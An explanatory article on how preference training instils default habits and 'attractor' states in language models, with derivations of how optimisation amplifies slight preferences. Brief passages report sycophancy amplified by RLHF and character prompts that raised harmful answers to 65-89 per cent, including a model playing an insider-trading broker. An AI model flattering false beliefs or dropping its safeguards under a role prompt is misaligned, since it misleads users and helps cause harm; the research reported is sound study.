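# Default behaviours left by preference training in language models, and what they crowd out

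## How a text predictor is trained into an assistant

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. They then train it further, usually in stages, to answer questions and carry out requests instead of just continuing them. In much of this further training, people compare answers, and the training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This leaves models with recognisable habits, such as breaking answers into bulleted lists, agreeing politely with the user and reasoning step by step, across very different requests. These habits are among a model's defaults, which are what it does when the prompt (the text it receives) doesn't specify how to answer.

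### One question at three stages

A pretrained language model has only learned to predict text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to answer a question. If the text is "How do I get a stain out of wool?", the model may well continue with "How do I get a stain out of silk?", because such questions often appear on the web in lists of similar ones. It may also produce a forum post about a ruined jumper, or some advice.

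In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) explains that a pretrained model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. The book also prints a real continuation from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the beginning of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same pretrained model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped. Both models supplied the correct name, and the difference in how they continued came from post-training, meaning all training after a model has learned to predict text.

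Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training the model on them. The model still learns to predict the next token, but developers normally train it only on the tokens in the answer, not those in the question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, whose example answers went into a training set of about 13,000 prompts. Recent training sets are much larger and rely on machine-written text. Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them from other language models. After this stage the model answers the wool question, perhaps with plain instructions to blot the stain with cool water and a little wool detergent, then dry the garment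 flat.

Preference training comes next. It works on whole answers and, unlike fine-tuning on examples, provides information about which answers are worse. Its data is also easier to collect, because people can say which of two answers they prefer more easily than they can write an expert one. The wool answer now tends to get longer. It might open with sympathy, give numbered steps under a bold heading, list things to avoid and end by offering advice for the particular stain. Lambert shows the same contrast with a question about sleeping better. The plain answer is a single sentence on bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room, while the elaborate one has headings, numbered "quick wins", bullets and a rule of thumb in bold. The plain answer comes from an early language model, so the pair illustrates the change in form but doesn't isolate its cause.

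### Turning comparisons into a score

People cannot judge every answer the model writes during training, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict human judgements. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to predict how much people would prefer that answer. Developers commonly build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a score.

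Ouyang and colleagues gathered the data for it by showing labellers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asking for a ranking. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so their 33,000 or so prompts went a long way. To get from comparisons to scores they used the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of paired choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x,A)) / [exp(r(x,A)) + exp(r(x,B))] = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B))

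Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x,A) is the score of answer A. The exponential function exp makes every score positive, and the fraction gives A's share of the total. The right-hand side writes the same share using σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped function that converts a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent.

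Training the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. If labellers picked the numbered answer about wool over the plain one 73 times in 100, the best-fitting gap between the two scores would be about 1. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

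The resulting score is a rough measure. Labellers in that project agreed with one another in about 73 per cent of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72 per cent accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70 per cent, so the scores carried over to people outside the training group, though these people were contractors on the same project. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values at large. A comparison also records that someone preferred the numbered answer but not why, so accuracy, tone and layout all end up in one score.

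### The objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, developers let the language model write answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 in the InstructGPT project), score them, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable. They do not chase the score without restraint. The quantity they maximise is

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability that it writes answer y to prompt x. E[r(x,y)] is the expected reward, which is the average score over the prompts and the model's own answers. π_ref is the reference model from which preference training starts, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models differ. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the models are identical, and it grows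 as π gives more probability to answers that were rare under π_ref. The larger the penalty strength β, the more reward a given departure from the reference model must bring in to be worthwhile.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a language model that strays far from such text can get high scores for bad answers. The penalty also keeps answers varied by discouraging the model from settling on one high-scoring answer.

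The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The best possible model, π∗, multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers to the prompt, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, π∗(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

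The proof starts by solving the formula for r(x,y), which gives β · log(π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x). Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π∗) for each prompt. The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π∗, so π∗ maximizes the objective.

With a very large β, the factor exp(r/β) is close to 1 for every answer, so the model stays almost unchanged. With a small β, even a modest difference in score can become a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. The formula only reweights the reference model's answers, so an answer with zero probability under that model still has zero probability afterwards, however high its score. Real training approaches the distribution the formula describes but doesn't reach it. Z(x) is a sum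 over every text the model could write, which is far too many to add up, so the algorithm works from samples and stops after a limited number of steps.

Reweighting also fits a popular view that post-training mostly draws out what the model learned in pretraining. Lambert accepts this for light post-training but doubts it for the heavier recipes now in use, where reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computation. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was still near the light end by that measure, since its reinforcement learning took about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model.

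### Other methods, and the order of the stages

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that when the reward is written in terms of π∗ and π_ref, as in the proof above, Z(x) cancels in any comparison between two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the human choices, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. β still controls the distance from the reference model.

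Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code runs as it should. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and used the method as a final stage, after fine-tuning and preference training. DeepSeek then applied it on a large scale to train R1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

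The training stages have no fixed order. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes in a model, lists the checkpoints (saved copies of a model in mid-training) that three open projects have released. OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developers of Apertus 1.5 8B put reinforcement learning before DPO and added a final alignment stage, while one branch of OLMo 3 7B skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning straight to the pretrained model. Such releases let outsiders look for the stage at which a habit appears; *Olmo 3* (2025) comes with data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage. The companies behind the leading commercial models publish much less, but Lambert describes their training as many rounds of these methods. Several recent open recipes train specialist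 models and then teach a single model from all of them. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten.

### Who is giving the instructions

When someone types the wool question into an app, the model usually receives more than the question. The software adds markers that give each piece of text in the conversation a role. The user message holds what the person typed. A system prompt, which the person normally never sees, often comes before it. It supplies background, such as the date, or standing instructions, such as to always talk like a pirate (Lambert's example).

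OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, divides the roles more finely. In the October 2025 version, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the app, and user messages from the person using it. When instructions conflict, system messages override developer messages, which override user messages. Fixed rules rank above all three, and no message can change them. Guidelines rank lowest, and even a hint from the context can override them.

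### Styles that developers chose and styles that they did not

Most of OpenAI's rules on style belong to that lowest level. By default, its models should sound professional and warm, answer directly before explaining, and write in Markdown, a notation that apps display as headings, bold type and lists. They should use bold type and bullets only where these help the reader scan the text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such defaults as a "best guess" for cases where nobody has stated a preference. If a user opens with slang, the model should reply in slang without being asked.

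Training also produces habits that nobody chose. The same article concedes that it can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the document, and OpenAI treats such conflicts as serious bugs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one unintended habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more frequent in ChatGPT's answers, and later models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors even more often. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select at the time, accounted for 2.5 per cent of all answers but two thirds of the uses of "goblin".

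OpenAI's researchers then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage the playful Nerdy style scored the versions with creatures higher in 76 per cent of the datasets they examined. They had applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet during training, mentions of creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate without that prompt. This is a company's audit of its own product, but the like-for-like comparison makes it much better evidence than users' impressions.

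Intended and unintended styles are not always easy to separate. OpenAI chose Markdown and a moderate use of lists, but it apparently did not intend as many lists as GPT-5.5 Instant produced. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 28 May 2026 announce an update to that model with fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". An earlier update, in March, cut back teasing phrases like "If you want…" in another model. A reader cannot tell from a bulleted answer about wool whether its layout was intended without knowing the developer's stated intentions and, as with the goblins, having some record of what the training rewarded.

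## What an attractor is in a language model's behaviour

A habit can be weak or strong whether or not the developer intended it. A model may use bullets only when nothing in the prompt suggests another layout, or it may drift back to them after a user has got it to write plain prose. Researchers call a habit that returns like this an "attractor", a term borrowed from mathematics.

### A term from dynamical systems

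A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. An attractor is a set of states that the system moves towards from many starting points and stays near after a small disturbance. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and rolls back if nudged. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin. If the marble is pushed over the rim, it leaves the basin and doesn't return.

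In a language model, the state is the text so far, and the rule is to draw the next token and add it. The text only gets longer, so a model can never go back to an earlier state, but a feature of the text, such as its layout, tone or topic, can come back. Because the software draws tokens at random, whether a feature comes back is a matter of probability. Anyone who claims that a model has an attractor therefore has to say which feature comes back and how often.

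People use "attractor" in two senses. For single answers, it means a default that recurs across unrelated prompts and that the model tends to return to after something moves it away. For example, bullet points are an attractor if a model uses them in answers about wool, sleep and tax law, and goes back to them when someone rewrites the start of an answer as prose. For long conversations, it means a state the conversation settles into, sometimes after dozens of turns. "End state" is a less ambiguous name for this second sense, because such a state may look nothing like the model's ordinary answers and so need not be a default.

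### Early observations

The use of the term "attractor" for model output goes back at least to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), in which a researcher known as Janus, at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared two OpenAI models, the pretrained davinci and the instruction-following text-davinci-002. When Janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that the question has no single answer, while davinci's replies varied widely. Text-davinci-002 often assigned the next token a probability above 99 per cent.

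Janus then changed a few words in the middle of an answer and let text-davinci-002 continue from there at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1, it samples according to the model's own probabilities. After a small change, the continuation fit the new wording but closed with almost the same sentence as before, which left the matter to each individual. When Janus inserted the odd remark that believers in bugs take "mere shadows to be substance", the closing sentence was identical word for word. A later edit broke the pattern, and the answer ended by calling bugs probably real. Janus defined attractors as states that generated text reliably converges to despite changes to its beginning, and found none like them in the pretrained model. Low temperature alone did not explain the effect, since raising it to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text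 became nonsense without first departing from the familiar answer.

Janus also passed on an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard to write positive text. The model turned every story into a wedding party, at least once by breaking off the plot and starting a new one. Although the anecdote is second-hand and the prompts all came from a collection of fiction, it describes a stronger attractor than the answers about bugs, since text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different kinds of prompt.

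Janus had blamed RLHF for the behaviour of text-davinci-002, but OpenAI had not trained that model by RLHF, and *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the error within weeks. According to a description OpenAI had just released, the company had fine-tuned the model on human-written answers and on model-written answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The model-written answers came from a mix of earlier models, so text-davinci-002 may have copied habits that some of them had acquired through RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from Conjecture in early 2023, reported a result that does not fit easily with that explanation. Text-davinci-002 had strongly favoured 97 when Janus asked it for a random number up to 100, but text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train by RLHF, showed no such preference on the same prompt. Janus's observations still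 hold, but they are weak evidence about which kind of training caused the behaviour.

In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) reported attractor states in Llama-2-7B, which Meta had released in pretrained and chat versions. Each version continued the words "Grace Hopper was" (Hopper was a computing pioneer) 200 times. The chat model's texts fell into four clusters, while the pretrained model's were scattered. The average similarity in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.35 for the chat model's texts and 0.16 for the pretrained model's. Mohammadi then took one of the chat model's descriptions and added "She was not" after its first sentence. After a few improbable words, the model returned to one of its usual descriptions.

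That return is a single illustrated example. Neither Janus nor Mohammadi counted how often a disturbed answer came back, and both used models that are now several generations old. Meta also trained the chat model with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so Mohammadi's comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Where long conversations settle

The best-known end state comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Researchers connected two copies of the model and let them talk freely. In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual themes. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. In 200 conversations of that length, the word "consciousness" appeared 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared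 in all but one conversation. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Anthropic gives the figure of 90 to 100 per cent only for the turn to consciousness, though later writers sometimes apply it to the whole progression.

Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests, in which the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. When the two copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual material appeared, so the state seems to require a conversation that they cannot end.

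Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* that a slight bias, almost invisible in one answer, grows when a model keeps building on its own output. If each reply were 10 per cent more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as effusive as the opening message (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17). A human partner would normally change the subject long before that. The explanation is plausible but doesn't account for why this bias grew and others did not.

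Other models reach different end states. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), a study from the MATS research programme, each model talked to itself in five 30-turn conversations, each opened with a different invitation to discuss anything. GPT-5.2 tended to design procedures and frameworks, Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others, and the open OLMo models had no clear end state. Five conversations per model is a small sample, but it is enough to show that end states differ and that a model need not have a distinctive one.

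*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) measured such differences on a larger scale. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty, with one side for and the other against. The debaters were either two copies of one model (self-play) or two different models (mixed play). Ko and Geiping converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then subtracted the average for the topic, so that a debate about zoos would not look different just because it mentioned animals.

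To see whether each model's self-play debates ended in a region of their own, they computed a basin separation score:

S(A) = min over B of D(A,B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance of model A's final replies from their own centre. D(A,B) is the average squared distance between a final reply by A and one by another model, B. The score uses the B nearest to A. The eight models' scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. All of them exceed 1, which Ko and Geiping take as evidence of separate basins.

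That inference fails because the score is never below 1. D(A,B) equals W(A) plus the average squared distance of B's replies from A's centre, so dividing by W(A) gives 1 plus a quantity that cannot be negative. Only the excess over 1 is informative, and it is less than 1 for four models (Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus). Gemini Flash's final replies are therefore closer, on average, to the centre of each of these models than that model's own final replies are. In five of the eight models, debates on different topics also ended further apart than they began. The end states are broad, overlapping regions, unlike the single point where a marble settles in a bowl.

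Two further checks give better support. When Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing roles with a neutral "discussant" role, the models still moved to different regions, so the debate format did not cause the difference. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the runs ended in similar regions.

Mixed play works as a disturbance, since each model hears a partner it would not meet in self-play. Ko and Geiping measured how far A moved towards B:

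α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

Here s_A and s_B are the points where the two models end in self-play, and m is where A ends when it debates B. A value of 0 means A did not move towards its partner, and 1 means it moved all the way. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67, with most others in between. On average, the two models in a pair ended 24 per cent closer together than in self-play, ranging from 68 per cent closer to 1 per cent further apart.

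The models in a pair also influenced each other unequally, and this was visible in their wording. A judge model rated Claude Haiku's replies highest for commentary on the conversation itself, and Haiku's partners picked up more of this habit than any other model's partners did. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite increased their partners' flattery the most.

The exact values of α deserve some caution because even a second self-play debate would not end exactly where the first did, and the formula counts part of that random difference as movement towards the partner. In mixed play, the models also moved away from the line between their own self-play end point and their partner's, by 73 to 89 per cent of the distance between those two points.

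### When models drift away from the default

If a language model's usual helpful assistant persona is an attractor, the model should return to it after a conversation has pulled it away. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of these characters to the model's default behaviour. A reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its default persona, so it can be used to check whether the model returns.

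Simulated users then held 100 conversations with each model on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed within their default range when helping with coding and writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just written and much less on where the model was before. This is reasonable but not certain, because they predicted from the messages alone, and users write those messages in response to earlier turns.

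These models returned to their default behaviour when a user asked an ordinary question, not by themselves, as a marble in a bowl would. In one conversation, a user had Qwen 3 32B play a broker of insider-trading tips, which took it far from its default. Requests for practical explanations then brought it back into its usual range. Lu and colleagues call this an "Assistant attractor", but they also write that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the persona, which fits their results better.

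How can the same kind of program drift so easily with a user and settle so firmly with a copy of itself? Suppose, as a simplification, that the position x of each reply depends only on the message before it. With a human user, each message brings in something new, and the model's position follows the user. With a copy as partner, the message is simply the previous reply, so the conversation runs by the rule

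x(t+1) = g(x(t))

where t counts the turns and g stands for the model's way of responding. Such a loop can settle at any point x∗ where g(x∗) = x∗. A small displacement from that point is multiplied by about g′(x∗), the slope of g there, at every turn. It dies away if the slope lies between −1 and 1, and it grows if the slope is steeper. Alexander's slight bias is a case of growth, which carries the conversation away from its ordinary opening until it reaches a point where it can settle. A strong end state in self-conversation is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do with a person.

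### Three tests for a habit

The evidence so far mixes several properties that are easier to judge separately. Let p(x) be the probability that a model's answer to prompt x has some feature, such as bullet points.

Frequency is the average of p(x) over a representative set of prompts. It means little unless it is compared with, for instance, the frequency in the reference model's output or in human writing.

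Breadth is the share of unrelated kinds of prompt on which p(x) clearly exceeds the comparison. An average doesn't measure breadth. If it is 50 per cent, the feature might appear in half the answers to every prompt or in every answer to half the prompts. The choice of prompts also affects which states are found. Bricknell's *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026) reports a "sensual" cluster among the states of the model DeepSeek-V3. Bricknell traced it to the input, since about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic.

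Return is the probability that the feature comes back after someone removes it from the text and lets the model continue. This is compared with how often the feature appears when a model without the habit continues the same text. Unlike a single edit, an instruction such as "don't use bullets" stays in the conversation and continues to discourage the habit, so it is a stronger result if the feature comes back despite the instruction.

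Bulleted answers probably score high on frequency and breadth in many models, since they appear in answers on unrelated subjects. The evidence on return is mixed. In the MATS study, a system prompt asked two copies of GPT-5.2 for natural conversation and prohibited nine things, including frameworks, decision trees and heavy formatting with bullets. The copies began with relaxed remarks about days that feel alike. By turn 22, one was asking the other to choose a word from each of two short menus so that it could prescribe a ten-minute task, and the last turn was a series of rules for writing a paragraph. The structured way of thinking had come back, though the published excerpts contain no bulleted lists. When the researchers kept the prohibitions and set climbing as the topic, three runs stayed on climbing, though in very technical detail.

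Refusal is best described as a default that depends on the type of request. When Lu and colleagues put harmful questions to their three models directly, only 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of replies were harmful. The questions spanned 44 categories of harm, so the caution is broad among harmful requests, but it does not affect harmless ones. Prompts that assigned the model a suitable character raised the rate of harmful answers to between 65 and 89 per cent. In one conversation with one model, the default returned after such a disturbance. Qwen, playing the insider-trading broker, had consistently answered unethical questions. After practical questions brought it back to its default range, it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the reruns.

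On present evidence, ChatGPT's goblins were a conspicuous habit and not an attractor. Gizmodo's *the goblins came back to haunt us* reports that "gremlin" became 52 per cent more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1, alongside a larger rise in "goblin". Both figures are relative, and a rare word can double in frequency and still be rare. The shares that OpenAI published for its Nerdy personality imply that "goblin" appeared about 78 times as often per Nerdy answer as per other answer, so the habit was heavily concentrated there, although it did spread beyond that personality. It would be easy to test whether the habit returns by deleting the creature from a half-finished answer and counting how often another turns up, but the published figures don't include such a test.

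### Mode collapse, bias and persona

Writers often swap "attractor" with three related terms. One is mode collapse, the concentration of a model's answers on a few of the many acceptable ones. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes it as a loss of variety after post-training, citing models that refuse to write poems without rhyme. One can observe it by asking a model the same question many times. When Mohammadi asked the Llama-2 chat model for 100 imaginary customers, nearly all were women and every one was between 28 and 35 years old. Identifying an attractor requires a disturbance and a comparison across different prompts. The comparison is needed because a model could always pick 97 when asked for a number and always pick 32 as a customer's age without the two answers sharing a pattern.

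A model can also have an attractor when its entropy, the usual measure of collapse, is high. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on one. Mohammadi measured entropy over the five most likely tokens, where the maximum is 2.32 bits, and found an average of 0.96 for the chat model and 1.48 for the pretrained one. A commenter on Conjecture's follow-up objected to relying on such token-by-token figures. Stories that all end in a wedding party may get there in very different ways, so a model may have many options at each word and still reach the same ending every time.

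A persona is a whole character, a set of traits that tend to appear together. The default assistant is calm, methodical and helpful, and a user can ask for a different character. Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant Axis already has a meaning in pretrained models, where pushing the activations along it produced more helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants. An attractor can be much smaller than a persona, such as a closing sentence about bugs, and it can persist when the character changes.

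Bias, the weakest of these terms, means only that a model's probabilities lean in some direction, by any amount. Davinci, the pretrained model in Janus's comparison, leaned slightly towards 42 when asked for a random number and gave most other numbers a similar chance. Text-davinci-002 put about 10 to 70 per cent of its probability on its most likely number, depending on the prompt. However, its choices were fairly even when the prompt imitated a Python session.

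## How optimisation turns slight preferences into near-certain habits

Preference training can turn a bias as slight as davinci's lean towards 42 into something a model does almost every time. At the training optimum, π∗(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), so the size of the change depends on the share of people who prefer an answer and on β, which developers usually set well below 1.

### From a majority to a multiplier

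Suppose the wool question has only two possible answers, one bulleted and one plain, and a share p of people prefer the bulleted one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p = σ(Δr), where Δr is the bulleted answer's lead in score. Solving for the lead gives

Δr = log(p/(1−p))

If 60 per cent of people prefer bullets, the odds p/(1−p) are 1.5 and the lead is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Now divide the optimum's formula for the bulleted answer by the same formula for the plain one. Z(x) cancels, which leaves

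π∗(bulleted)/π∗(plain) = [π_ref(bulleted)/π_ref(plain)] · (p/(1−p))^(1/β)

Training multiplies the reference model's odds of writing one answer rather than another by the human preference odds raised to the power 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model. If 60 per cent of people prefer a bulleted answer and 40 per cent prefer plain prose, the preference odds are 1.5. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model wrote the two answers equally often, the trained model writes the bulleted one about 98 per cent of the time.

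The penalty for diverging from the reference model is too small to prevent this. Moving from 50 to 98 per cent raises the expected reward by about 0.20. The KL divergence of that move is about 0.61, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.06. Even giving up plain prose altogether would raise the penalty only to β · log 2, or about 0.07.

The following table gives the optimum's share of the preferred answer when both answers start level.

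| People who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The final share of a behaviour also depends on its starting share. Suppose the reference model asks what the stain is in 2 per cent of answers, and people prefer that behaviour in 40 per cent of comparisons. Its odds start at 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020, and training multiplies them by (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 0.017. The behaviour falls to about 0.04 per cent, or one answer in 2,800. If people had preferred it in 60 per cent of comparisons, it would have risen to 54 per cent.

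### When answers of one kind differ in quality

These examples assume that all bulleted answers get the same score, and all plain ones too. Real answers also differ in accuracy, tone and much else. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that allows for this. Their subject is agreement with users' false beliefs, but the theorem holds for any feature. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. With β as defined here (theirs is the inverse), the change in the feature's frequency is

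E_π∗[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is positive if the average of exp(r/β) is higher over the reference model's answers with the feature (m₁) than over those without it (m₀). Training multiplies the odds that an answer has the feature by m₁/m₀.

Averages of exponentials depend heavily on the highest values, so a few excellent answers can determine whether training makes a feature more common. Suppose every plain answer scores 0, nine-tenths of the bulleted ones score −0.2 and the remaining tenth score 0.5. Bulleted answers then have the lower average score and lose about 53 per cent of comparisons. At β = 1, training makes them slightly rarer. At β = 0.1, it multiplies their odds by about 15, because the best tenth contributes nearly all of the average of exponentials. The share of comparisons a feature wins is therefore only a rough guide to what training will do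 to it, and when β is small, a feature that loses most comparisons can still become more common.

Shapira and colleagues also note that the change is proportional to the share of answers that have the feature before training, multiplied by the share that don't. They infer that amplification almost disappears when the reference model nearly always behaves one way. This is right when the feature starts extremely close to 0 or 100 per cent, or when the training pressure is weak. But a strong enough reward can overcome a low starting share, as the rise from 2 to 54 per cent shows.

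A reward model can also amplify a feature without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar covariance formula for this method, but here no answer can become more than N times as likely. If 2 per cent of answers show a behaviour, sampling with N = 10 can raise that to at most 18 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten answers shows it.

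### Majority opinions

The same arithmetic applies when raters disagree about opinions. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that when a share p of raters prefers answer y, the optimal model gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β). For two answers, this is the multiplier derived above. The paper reports that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises p to a power between 10 and 100.

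The theorem extends to more than two answers if a single set of scores can describe people's preferences. In that case p is the share who like an answer best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on reducing income inequality in which 55 per cent choose a higher minimum wage, 20 per cent education, 15 per cent a universal basic income and 10 per cent tax cuts. If the reference model gives all four answers equally often, the optimal model at β = 0.1 recommends the minimum wage more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

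They expect the same for synonyms, arguing that a trained model will nearly always use one of two words even if people hardly care which. If preferences are exactly even, the multiplier is 1 and nothing changes. A 51 per cent preference for one word raises its use from 50 per cent to 60 per cent at β = 0.1 and to 98 per cent at β = 0.01, so the claim holds only towards the lower end of the usual range of β.

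Experiments by Slocum and colleagues support the general account. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and measured its calibration from the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice tests. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent sure. DPO made the model's calibration significantly worse. They then trained versions with extra weight on varied output, which lowers the exponent that training applies to preferences. These versions were better calibrated than the model had been before DPO, with similar accuracy. The preference data stayed the same, so the overconfidence must have come largely from the objective.

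Amplifying a majority preference can improve a model. In the data used for one set of chat experiments, raters disagreed in 37 per cent of cases, and researchers think much of this was random error. If so, amplification works like a majority vote among unreliable judges and brings the model closer to what most of them would choose on reflection. It does harm when the disagreement reflects real differences in taste or opinion. The training objective cannot distinguish error from real disagreement, because both appear in the data as the same percentages.

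Setting β to 1 would make the model match people's preferences exactly only if the reference model favoured no answer over another. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) introduces the term "preference collapse" for cases where the reference model's bias overwhelms people's preferences. If the reference model gives one answer 99 per cent of the time and 60 per cent of people prefer the other, the optimal model at β = 1 gives the preferred answer only 1.5 per cent of the time.

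### When several answers are equally good

Many requests have several answers of much the same quality, such as jokes about coffee or correct solutions to an equation. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, ask whether the objective has a varied optimum in such cases. They start from the ratio between any two answers:

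log[π∗(y₁)/π∗(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

They find two ways in which the optimum itself can be narrow, even with unlimited computation and perfect training. One is a small β combined with slightly different rewards. At β = 0.001, a commonly used value, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as a rival that started out equally likely.

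The other case arises when rewards are exactly equal, as they usually are for correct answers checked by a program. The second term is then zero, so the ratio stays what it was in the reference model. If that model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change this ratio.

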